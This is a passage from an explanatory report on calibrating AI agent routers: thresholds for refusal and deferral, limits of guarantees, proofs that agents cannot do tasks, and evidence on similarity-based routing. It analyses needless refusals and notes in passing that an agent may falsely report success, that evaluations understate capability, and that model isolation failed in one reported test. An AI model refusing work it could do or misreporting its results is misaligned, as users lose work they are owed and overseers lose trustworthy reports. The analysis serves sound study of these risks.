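
The method also works in the other direction. Call a query solvable if the agent that the router picks would answer it correctly. To limit needless refusals, the firm calibrates on solvable queries only and counts a refusal as the error. If r of n solvable queries fall below the threshold, the firm makes the threshold as strict as it can while

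(r + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ β

A new solvable query then has at most a β chance of being refused, averaged over calibration samples as before. This guarantee requires the solvable queries to be exchangeable with one another, but it doesn't depend on the unsolvable ones.

The firm's 100 old queries include 60 solvable ones. With β = 5%, the router may refuse at most two of these, since 3/61 is 4.9%. Refusing the last group of 20 queries loses one correct answer, and refusing the last two groups loses ten. No single threshold meets both targets, because the router must answer about 80% of queries to meet this one but can answer only 40% to meet the 5% target for accepted errors.

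Two thresholds can satisfy the bounds on both errors and needless refusals. The router accepts the 40 highest-scoring queries, refuses the 20 lowest-scoring and defers the 40 in between to the human expert. Both bounds hold because deferred queries count as neither accepted nor refused. The agents would have got 23 of the deferred queries right and 17 wrong. A better score would narrow the gap between the thresholds and leave fewer queries for the expert. Whether deferring is worth the expert's time depends on how harmful errors and refusals are, as discussed earlier.

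A bound on refusals of solvable queries does not say what share of all refusals are needless. Suppose that 80% of 10,000 queries are solvable, and that the router refuses 5% of the solvable queries and 90% of the unsolvable ones. It refuses 400 solvable queries and 1,800 unsolvable ones, so 18% of its refusals are needless. That share depends heavily on how capable the agents are:

| Solvable queries | Needless refusals | Justified refusals | Share of refusals that are needless | Error rate among answers |
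|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 4,500 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 400 | 1,800 | 18% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 475 | 450 | 51% | 0.6% |

As the agents improve, a refusal becomes weaker evidence that they could not have answered the query. When they can answer 95% of queries, most of the queries the router refuses are ones they could have answered.

The 90% in this example is not guaranteed either. Calibration limits how many solvable queries the router refuses, but the number of unsolvable ones it catches depends on the score. If the score is unrelated to whether a query is solvable, a router that refuses 5% of solvable queries also refuses 5% of unsolvable ones.

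*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tests this kind of calibration on software that checks whether face photos meet a standard for identity documents. It calibrates separately on photos that break a rule, much as the firm would calibrate separately on solvable queries. The share of these photos covered stayed close to the target, unlike with ordinary thresholds. But ordinary thresholds did as well or better on false positives at a similar rate of abstention. Separate calibration controlled one type of error without making the system more accurate overall.

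### Why the guarantee does not cover each query

A 5% bound on accepted errors applies on average over queries, so the system can still fail every time on a small group of them. If 4% of the firm's queries are about family trusts, the system could accept them all, answer them all wrongly and still meet the target, provided it made few other mistakes.

The firm can calibrate separately for trust questions if it has enough of them. With a 5% target, it needs at least 19 graded examples before the router can answer any, and many more if some of the answers are wrong. It can also calibrate separately for other groups of queries that it defines in advance, but not for each individual query.

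Suppose a rule keeps the chance of accepting a wrong answer at or below 5% for every possible query, whatever the agents and the facts are like. Consider a question outside the graded sample, such as a new one about a trust. The agent's answer could be right under one version of the tax code and wrong under another, even if the same graded answers are correct under both. The answer and its score are identical in both cases, so the rule must accept the answer with the same probability in each. That probability can be at most 5%, because the answer is wrong in one case. The same argument applies to almost any newly worded question, so the rule would refuse at least 95% of them.

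Barber, Candès and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for prediction intervals in 2021. A guarantee for individual queries needs an extra assumption, such as that an agent's chance of success changes little between similar queries, and it may not hold if that assumption is false.

### When the queries or the pool change

A threshold calibrated on one kind of query can fail on another. Chen and Li set thresholds on DAPO math problems and then used them on the harder Omni-MATH. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the DAPO thresholds accepted every usable answer, and 9.8% or 12.8% of problems got a wrong answer, depending on the length limit, against a target of 6.5%. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems, without retraining the model, lowered these figures to 3.7% and 5.8%.

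Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests, with a limit of 10% on errors among accepted answers. The systems exceeded the limit in 14 of the tests. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better overall, and where it met the limit, it refused 75% to 100% of queries. The models' average loss on the new datasets was at least 40%, so any method would have had to refuse at least a third of queries to meet the limit.

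Another method stayed within the limit in all 16 cases by withholding answers whenever it could not confirm that the risk was low enough. It requires checking whether its answers were correct, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that without this information, no method that gives any answers can guarantee staying within the limit under arbitrary changes. This gives the firm another reason to keep grading a sample of refused queries.

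If only the mix of queries has changed, the firm can sometimes correct for it without new grading. For example, if trust questions have gone from 4% of queries to 12%, it can triple their share of the weight in its sample. This works only if the new trust questions are similar to the old ones. The refusal minimum still applies.

Changing the pool also invalidates the threshold. A new agent, an updated language model or an extra tool can change both the answers and their scores. The firm can reuse its old queries, but it has to run the new system on them, grade any answers that have changed and recalculate the threshold. A provider may also update its language model without telling the firm, so occasional checks on new queries are worthwhile even when the firm has changed nothing.

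Reusing the same graded queries also weakens the guarantee. If the firm tries 20 versions of its router and keeps the one with the best result, that version may just happen to suit those queries. Sun and colleagues avoid this by choosing their cascade on one set of queries and checking it on another. They also warn that their guarantee does not hold if an operator tries several risk budgets and then picks one based on which passed.

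## What would prove that an agent cannot do a task?

Calibration can limit how many answerable queries a router refuses on average, but it does not show that any particular refusal was justified. To show that, the firm would have to prove that its agents cannot do the task. The firm rarely needs such a proof to refuse a query, because a low estimate of success is enough. It needs one when it relies on its agents being unable to do something, for example when it promises its bank that no agent can make a payment without approval.

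### The claim in full

Let U be the set of permitted ways of using agent a on task x. Each way u specifies a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts and a time limit. Write p(a, x, u) for the chance of success when someone uses the agent in that way. The agent is unable to do the task, at level ε, if

p(a, x, u) ≤ ε for every u in U

The success probability p(a, x) used so far describes one set of conditions, u. A low value is therefore evidence about that u, but the claim that an agent cannot do a task covers every u, including the one with the prompt that suits the agent best.

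For a pool, the bound has to hold for every agent and every permitted combination of agents. The tax agent may know the rules for a family trust but make mistakes when adding up hundreds of share sales, while the coding agent can do the sums but doesn't know the rules. Neither could do the whole task alone, but they might manage it together. Ten agents can form 1,023 different teams, counting single agents, even before anyone assigns roles. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in explaining how developers could argue that a large AI system is safe. The developer first assesses what each part could do alone, then what the parts could do together.

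An agent's failure under one prompt is weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Suppose there are 50 reasonable ways to word the trust question, and the tax agent always succeeds with the two that mention a tax treaty and always fails with the other 48. A test that uses one wording picked at random has a 96% chance of missing this ability, even if it repeats that wording 1,000 times. But an employee who finds a wording that works can use it every time. The example is extreme, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that changes to prompts can significantly affect systems' benchmark performance.

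Test scores can understate what an agent can do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. A single success disproves inability at ε = 0, but repeated failures don't prove it, because the agent might succeed if used in a way that wasn't tested.

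### Counting failures

Repeated failures do give an upper bound for one fixed way of using an agent. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of n failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. After 100 failures, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3%. The general formula is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. To make a joint claim about ten agents, the firm can allow each bound a 0.5% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. The chance that any of the ten is wrong is then at most 5%.

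| Trials per agent, all failures | Upper bound for one agent | Upper bound for each of ten agents jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.53% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

A single success in 100 trials would raise the upper bound on one agent's success rate from 3.0% to 4.7%, as calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of bounding a proportion.

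These bounds apply to one attempt. If a user can try 20 times, an agent with a 2.95% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in about 45% of cases. That matters most when the user can tell which attempt worked, as with a password. To get a 3% bound for 20 attempts directly, the firm has to treat each batch of 20 as one trial, so it needs 100 batches, or 2,000 attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tax database was down all afternoon, 100 failures that afternoon may amount to one piece of evidence.

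Even a perfect set of trials doesn't cover other prompts or other tasks. The firm could draw its test prompts at random from a large collection, but this would only bound the average, like the bounds on average error discussed earlier. An average of 3% could mean that 3% of the prompts work every time. The number of trials also grows quickly when the firm tests combinations of agents. For a single prompt and a single trust question, running 100 trials for each of the 1,023 teams would take 102,300 trials, and the joint bound would still be 9.4%.

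### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers of the most capable models face the same gap between test results and the claims they want to make, such as that a model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Some make such claims as part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

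An inability argument is the simplest kind. Clymer and colleagues define it as the claim that AI systems could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. They compare it to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant who can't walk. The argument has six parts:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to cause harm, has identified strategies that could work.
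2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks", chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them.
4. Such training reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
5. The model will stay unable for as long as it is in use.
6. The red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as the users and the model itself.

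Only part 3 is a test result. The other parts connect it to the claim about every realistic use, and the developer has to argue for each of them. Clymer and colleagues expect part 6 to be difficult because a red team will inevitably miss some strategies. They also warn that software built around a model after the tests can make it more capable.

Their remedy is to leave a margin of safety by testing whether a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. If it does, small improvements in how people use it are unlikely to matter. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins.

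*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. One of its claims is that a model cannot enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The pass mark is based on how well people at each skill level do on the same puzzles.

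The template also lists objections that could defeat the argument, such as that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles the model is bad at. Goemans and colleagues assume, without giving evidence, that they have identified all the main reasons why a test might understate ability. They also avoid numerical risk thresholds, because nobody can yet evaluate these reliably for advanced AI. The template therefore gives a reasoned case for inability, but it has no ε and is not a proof.

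Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them but that later ones would have to argue that dangerous capabilities will not be used to cause unacceptable harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, so OpenAI was no longer relying on an inability argument for that risk.

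Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability. According to a LessWrong post, *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, Anthropic then asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level worker there within three months. Eleven said no. Anthropic interviewed the other five again but not the eleven, which the post criticises as uneven scrutiny. A small survey is a poor replacement for tests that cannot support a margin of safety because the model scores near their maximum.

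If a firm that routes queries wrongly concludes that an agent cannot do a task, the result is usually a needless refusal. The same mistake in a safety case is more serious, because it may lead to the release of a dangerous model. But the firm's agents, too, will seldom fall far short of what a task requires, because they probably run on strong general models.

### Limits on what a transformer can compute

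A mathematical proof could show that an agent cannot do a task whatever the prompt. Essentially all large language models use the transformer, a design that processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

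Many problems that need a long series of dependent steps are probably outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input's length. Most researchers doubt this, but until someone settles the question, a proof that such a transformer cannot solve some problem in P has to assume that the two classes differ.

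If a transformer's arithmetic precision stays fixed however long the input is, the transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack the majority gate. This limit is unconditional, and it means that no such transformer can correctly decide, at every input length, whether a string of 0s and 1s has more 1s than 0s.

These limits apply to a transformer that answers at once. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can read them back and use them as memory. In the counting problem, it could go through the string and write down a running total. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey combines their results with those of others:

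| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Only problems solvable in a time of about n² |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The rows assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length and use slightly different idealised versions of the transformer.

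Tools remove the limits with less work from the model. An agent that can run programs only has to write a short program to count the digits. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which includes its instructions and tools. The limits in the table apply to the bare model, but a router sends queries to the deployed system.

The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, while real models have a maximum input, such as 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A proof that a transformer can't do a task at every length doesn't rule out success on every input that fits. The table also shows only what a transformer could do with the right internal settings, which training may never find. These results don't help with the family trust question, because the tax agent's difficulty there is with the law rather than circuit depth.

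### What Rice's theorem excludes

No program can examine an arbitrary agent and always decide correctly whether it can do a given task. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "gives the right answer to this tax question".

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program, one can build an agent that runs the program, ignores the result, and then prints the right answer to the tax question. This agent answers the question if and only if the program finishes, so a test that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

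But the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular agents. For example, an agent whose code always prints "I can't help with that" cannot answer the tax question.

The theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. A deployed model has fixed internal settings, a maximum input and a maximum output, so it has a finite number of possible prompts and replies. If the firm had an automatic way to check whether a reply is correct, a computer could in principle go through every prompt, add up the probabilities of the correct replies to each one, and report the highest total. The same is true of an agent with tools, if the tools and their data are finite and every run has a time limit.

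In the finite case, there are too many possible prompts for any computer to check one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, so a practical proof needs a way to avoid checking each one.

### A missing key

One shortcut is to find something that the task requires and the agent does not have. Suppose the bank makes a payment only if it receives a random six-digit code sent to the finance director's phone, and it allows three guesses. The tax agent has no access to the phone, so its guesses cannot depend on the code. Its chance of making the payment is therefore at most three in a million, whatever the prompt and however capable the model. This is a proof of inability with ε = 0.000003.

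The same reasoning applies to missing information. Mahran states as a lemma that an agent's output cannot depend on a distinction the agent does not perceive. Suppose two employees ask the same question in the same words, but one owes €4,000 and the other €9,000 because their brokerage statements differ. An agent with no information about the statements gives any given answer with the same probability in both cases. Its chances of being right in the two cases therefore add up to at most 100%, so they can't both be above 50%. With 100 equally likely amounts, its average chance of being right is at most 1%.

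This is the most practicable of the proofs because the firm examines its own access rules instead of billions of numbers inside a model. It can also cover every combination of agents in one check:

1. List every key, tool and data source that any agent in the pool holds.
2. Add everything that the agents could obtain by using what is on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new appears.

If the payment key is not on the final list, none of the 1,023 teams can make a payment that requires it. Neither the firm's tax agent nor its coding agent has the key, but the coding agent can read a configuration file that contains it. Step 2 therefore adds the key to the list, and the proof fails. The tax agent could get a payment made by asking the coding agent.

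The proof holds only if the missing item is necessary and the agent cannot get the information elsewhere. It is easy to misjudge what is necessary. In the benchmark described earlier that removes tools to create impossible tasks, a few of the removed tools turned out not to be essential. The information may also be available from an unexpected source, such as the model's memory of its training, as the experiment with the refusing search tool showed.

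People are also part of the surrounding system. The finance director might read out the code if the agent sends a convincing message, or someone might change the agent's permissions without repeating the check.

Finally, the software that enforces the rules has to work. Clymer and colleagues would call this a control argument, because it relies on restrictions around the model. They compare it to a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is in jail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 test in which the isolation around OpenAI's models failed.

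A structural proof can show that an agent can't take an action or get a fact, but not that it lacks the skill for a task. If the tax agent has every document it needs for the family trust question, the access list can't show that it is unable to work out the answer. When an agent lacks a key it needs, it may still try the task or falsely report success, so the router should rely on the access list rather than on the agent to refuse.

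### Proofs from a model's internal numbers

To prove that an agent cannot do a task, researchers would have to reason about the model itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned this way about tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its only task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

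The simplest proof is to run a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 models. Testing every input would be infeasible for a language model, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the models work. They found that a model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. One of their proofs therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and calculates a worst case for the rest.

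| Proof | Calculations required | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the model's mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because parts of each model remain unexplained. A proof has to assume that these parts combine in the most harmful way, even if they hardly matter in practice. For some of the short proofs, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was below 0.001%, which is too low to be useful.

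These are proofs of ability. The method allows any way of scoring, so a researcher could score failures instead and obtain an upper bound on success. But this would only bound the average over all inputs, and a proof of inability has to hold even for the best prompt.

Gross and colleagues also had to devise the proofs by hand. A successor, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), shows how, in principle, to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in several layers with one shared set of features. The main experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, about 4,000 times larger than the models Gross and colleagues used. The method gave a meaningful bound for single processing steps inside the model but not for the whole model.

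The errors grow too quickly from layer to layer. If e is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest possible error after the next is

K × e + d

where K is how much the layer can magnify an existing error and d is the new error it adds. With K = 2 and d = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer but more than 10 after ten layers. The method is not yet practical for large models.

Proofs about much larger models are possible if they cover only one prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the chance that a model's reply has some property. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and sends each finished reply to an automatic checker. Suppose the checked replies to a tax question include correct ones with a total probability of 5% and wrong ones with a total of 85%.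 The remaining 10% is unexplored, so the chance of a correct reply is between 5% and 15%. To prove that a model has at most a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, the program would have to find wrong replies with a total probability of at least 99%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, insecure code and toxic language. On 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, the upper bound on Llama-3.3-70B's chance of giving a non-toxic reply averaged 23.7%. Each prompt took about two minutes.

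However, the replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of replies to explore grows rapidly with length. An agent may write thousands of tokens and call several tools before it answers. The method also requires the probability of each next token, so it cannot be used with models that a firm can access only through a provider's service.

The four routes to a proof compare as follows:

| Route | What it proves | Main assumptions | Scale reached |
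|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Success chance of at most 3% after 100 failures, with 95% confidence | Independent trials; same prompt, tools and task in use as in the test | Any agent, but only one way of using it per set of trials |
| Computational | No transformer of a certain kind can solve a problem for inputs of every length | Few or no intermediate steps; no tools; often an unproven conjecture | Models of any size, but no limit for inputs of bounded length |
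| Structural | No prompt or team of agents can complete an action without a required item, except by a lucky guess | The item is necessary; the access list is complete; the enforcement works | Whole pools with models of any size, for actions and facts but not skill |
| Verification | Bounds on success calculated from the model itself | Access to the model's internal numbers or token probabilities; an automatic check of success | About 8,300 parameters for a whole model on one simple task; 70 billion for one prompt and replies of up to 32 tokens |

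## Can similarity-based routing show that no agent is able?

None of the four routes to a proof of inability uses similarity between texts, and similarity doesn't provide a fifth. If every agent failed on the old queries most like a new one, a router that keeps past results can reasonably guess that every agent will fail on the new one too, and act on that guess. To prove it, the firm would have to know how much an agent's chance of success can change between similar queries, and testing can't establish that.

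### The case for relying on neighbours

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, argues that nearest-neighbour routing works well because similar queries benefit from similar models. Li tested this on ten pools of models and scored each router out of 100 by the area under its curve of accuracy against cost. Averaging the results of 100 neighbours scored 52.7, compared with 40.4 for picking at random and 64.9 for the oracle. A linear model scored slightly higher, at 53.1. More complex networks scored between 46.4 and 51.8 and took at least 13 times as long to choose a model.

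Li explains this result with a condition called δ-locality. For an agent a and any two queries x and x′,

if d(x, x′) < δ, then |u(a, x) − u(a, x′)| < g(δ)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings, u is the value of the agent's answer minus its cost, and g(δ) is a bound that falls to zero as δ does. So each agent must do about equally well on two queries that are close enough together.

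If the condition holds, then by Li's theorem a nearest-neighbour router needs a number of stored queries proportional to (1/δ)ᴰ, where D is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Li estimates that D is between 2 and 28 for the queries in RouterBench, although each embedding contains 768 numbers. The router can need fewer examples than a trained network when D is small, but it needs far more when D is large. Halving δ multiplies the number of examples by 4 if D is 2, and by about 268 million if D is 28.

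As evidence for locality, Li measured how strongly the models' scores on one query correlated with their scores on another. The correlation weakened as the distance between the queries grew. This relationship was strong on two of the benchmark's test sets, at −0.82 for science questions and −0.88 for school mathematics.

This is good evidence that neighbours help a router choose among models, but weak evidence about whether any model will succeed. Suppose three agents have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 on one query, and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 on its neighbour. The correlation is 1, because the agents rank in the same order with the same gaps. A router that relied on the first query would pick the best agent for the second, but it would expect a 95% chance of success when the real chance is 25%. The correlation is undefined for a query that every model fails, because all the scores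 are equal.

Li's theorem has a similar gap. It limits regret, which is how much worse the router's choice is than the best available one. If all the firm's agents cost the same and are certain to fail on the family trust question, every choice has zero regret.

### What a bound from neighbours would need

To bound an agent's chance of success, the firm needs a condition on the success probability itself. The simplest version says that the probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance:

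|p(a, x) − p(a, x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

If the agent's success probability on a tested query x′ is known, this gives a limit for the new query x:

p(a, x) ≤ p(a, x′) + L · d(x, x′)

Suppose the embeddings of two tax questions are 0.02 apart, and the tax agent answers one correctly 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The probability differs by 0.8, so L must be at least 0.8/0.02 = 40. If the agent never succeeds on an old query, the limit on its success probability for a new query 0.025 away is then 0 + 40 × 0.025 = 1, which doesn't rule out any success probability.

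A distance of 0.025 is very small. For vectors of length 1, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.9997. The employee's tax question and the tax agent's description had a similarity of 0.89, which corresponds to a distance of 0.47.

In practice, the firm also has to estimate the success probability on the old query. After 100 failures in 100 trials, its upper bound is about 3%, as calculated earlier. The limits for a new query are then:

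| Distance from the failed query | Limit if L = 4 | Limit if L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.2% | 5% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 83% |
| 0.025 | 13% | None |

Even with L = 40, these limits could sometimes justify a refusal. With a penalty of w = 4 for wrong answers, the router should refuse when the chance of success is below 80%, and a failed query within about 0.019 would be close enough to justify that. To show that the agent has at most a 5% chance, the failed query would have to be within 0.0005, about 40 times closer. By the formula in Li's theorem, spacing stored queries 40 times more closely would require 1,600 times as many of them if D is 2, and about 10⁴⁵ times as many if D is 28.

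The firm would need a nearby failure for every agent in the pool. The failures and the value of L would also have to hold for every permitted way of using the agents, not just the one tested.

### Why testing cannot establish L

Each pair of tested queries gives a minimum for L, as the two tax questions did, but no number of pairs gives a maximum. Suppose the firm tests 10,000 queries and the steepest change it finds implies an L of at least 5. The agent might still always answer correctly an untested query that is 0.001 away from one it always fails, which would make L at least 1,000. The 10,000 results would be the same whether or not such a query exists, so the firm could rule it out only by testing every possible query.

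A random sample can show only that such queries are rare, and the bound has to hold for the particular query being refused.

A finite L may not even exist. Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, such as 512 tokens for the small, widely used all-MiniLM-L12-v2. If the router cuts off longer queries at that limit, two queries that differ only after the cutoff get the same embedding. The distance between them is 0, so if the agent can answer only one of them, no value of L satisfies the condition. The same problem arises when a query is repeated after the agent has lost a tool it needs to answer it.

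Short queries can also be similar but differ greatly in difficulty. A question about a revocable trust and one about an irrevocable trust can have nearly identical wording, but the tax rules can be quite different. A single changed detail can also matter a lot in the paired tasks used to test whether agents stop when they should.

The firm could instead assume a value of L based on what it knows about the task. In long multiplication, for example, an agent's success rate might fall steadily as the numbers get longer. But the bound would then rest on the firm's knowledge of multiplication, and the number of digits would be a better measure of distance than an embedding. The firm could also try to derive L from the agent's weights. Existing bounds of that kind grow too quickly from layer to layer to be useful for large models, and they would not apply directly to distances computed by a separate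 embedding model.

### What neighbours have in common

Locality might still hold well enough on average to be useful. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined what a query shares with its neighbours. It used two benchmarks, RouterBench and SPROUT, with about 79,000 queries in total and pools of 11 and 13 models from 2023 and 2024. Each benchmark combines several test sets, such as school mathematics or programming, which the paper calls families.

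When the stored results covered every family, about 96% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours in RouterBench came from its own family, and about 97% in SPROUT. A much simpler router, which looks up the best model for the query's topic, did almost as well as the nearest-neighbour router. Its utility (accuracy minus weighted cost, averaged over 13 weights) was only 0.005 and 0.007 lower on the two datasets. Neighbours therefore mostly indicate a query's task type, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that routers learn little about individual queries.

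Torti and colleagues also measured whether neighbours are equally difficult, which is the most direct evidence on whether similarity can reveal inability. For each query, they calculated the share of models that solved it and compared this with the shares for its ten nearest neighbours on the same topic:

| Benchmark | Average difference from neighbours | Average difference from random queries on the same topic |
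|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 24.6 points | 25.7 points |
| SPROUT | 18.6 points | 24.7 points |

On RouterBench, a neighbour was only 4% closer in difficulty than a random query on the same topic. On SPROUT it was 25% closer, although Torti and colleagues note that this may partly reflect subtopics that the labels don't capture. Some of the remaining difference is due to chance, but once a router has identified the topic, similarity still adds little information about how many models can answer.

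### When a whole type of task is missing

Torti and colleagues then removed one family at a time from the stored results and routed its queries using the others. On average, 78% of a query's neighbours in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT came from a single other family. Queries from the removed family were placed near a family with a similar topic or format.

The family that supplied the most neighbours was often a poor guide to the differences between models. For each missing family and each weight on cost, Torti and colleagues worked out which remaining family best predicted those differences. The best predictor was also the main source of neighbours in only 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. A family picked at random would have matched the best predictor in about 15 or 16 cases on each benchmark.

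As a result, nearest-neighbour routing did no better than always using the best single model:

| Method | Utility on RouterBench | Utility on SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Neighbours by text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Neighbours by text embedding, same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Neighbours by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted family averages, by hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

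Li found that nearest-neighbour routing coped well with unfamiliar data. When Li trained routers on one RouterBench test set and tried them on another, the nearest-neighbour router's score fell by 2.6 points, the smallest drop of the 12 routers tested. But that comparison did not include the best single model, and a router that gives most queries to one good model will also lose little on unfamiliar data.

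The "hidden state" rows replace the text embedding with activations from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The router runs the query through 21 of the model's layers and uses the last token's activations as the query's vector. The nearest-neighbour method is otherwise the same, and its utility rose by 0.039 on RouterBench and 0.020 on SPROUT.

Much of the improvement on RouterBench seems to come from recognising the answer format. About 76% of the neighbours found with text embeddings had the same format as the query (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with almost all of those found with hidden states. Restricting the text-embedding search to neighbours with the query's format recovered about 90% of the gain on RouterBench, but only about a quarter on SPROUT.

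Hidden states also improved the estimates of success that a refusal would depend on, reducing their average squared error by 14% on RouterBench and 22% on SPROUT. However, most of the gain in utility on RouterBench came from better cost predictions. When cost had no weight, no router beat the best single model on either benchmark, whether it used text embeddings or hidden states.

The method in the last row of the table uses whole families of queries instead of neighbours. A classifier estimates how much the query resembles each known family, and the router averages the models' results over the families, weighted by those estimates. This method had the highest utility of the methods listed on both benchmarks, but it is unlikely to detect one impossible question among many routine ones of the same type.

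### New kinds of coding task

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, ran a similar test with newer models. Their benchmark, CodeRouterBench, has about 10,000 coding tasks and graded results from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The routers could learn from 7,080 short tasks of nine types, such as fixing a bug or completing a function. Zhou and colleagues tested them on 2,919 more tasks of the same types, then on a new type of task in which a model works as an agent, navigating a software project and changing files over many steps.

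| Method | Score on familiar types | New agentic tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| Random model | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 for everything | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Oracle | 57.0% | 75.9% |

The nearest-neighbour router beat Opus 4.6 on the familiar types but did worse than random on the agentic tasks. It probably sent most of them to cheap models, since it cost about $10 in total, compared with $89 for Opus 4.6 alone. Some cheap models were excellent at short tasks. Qwen3-Max, for example, was the best of the eight at writing tests but solved only 9% of the agentic tasks.

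Zhou and colleagues report 176 agentic tasks, but their percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if there were 112. If there were 112, the model chosen by the nearest-neighbour router failed on 96 tasks, and another model in the pool solved 69 of those. So when the agent chosen by a similarity router fails, that is weak evidence that the whole pool would fail.

Zhou and colleagues' ACRouter keeps learning during use. It runs the code that the chosen model writes, scores and stores the result, then looks up similar past tasks before choosing a model for the next one. New results probably helped on the agentic tasks, but they don't fully explain performance, since a small language model trained to route solved 55.4% without any memory of new results. In a later run, GPT-5.4 alone solved 75.0%, more than any of the routers.

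Lv and Sun report a similar failure. They gave existing routers training data on general knowledge, school mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following, then tested them on harder mathematics, programming and conversation. The routers did no better than choosing a model at random.

### Are there enough dimensions?

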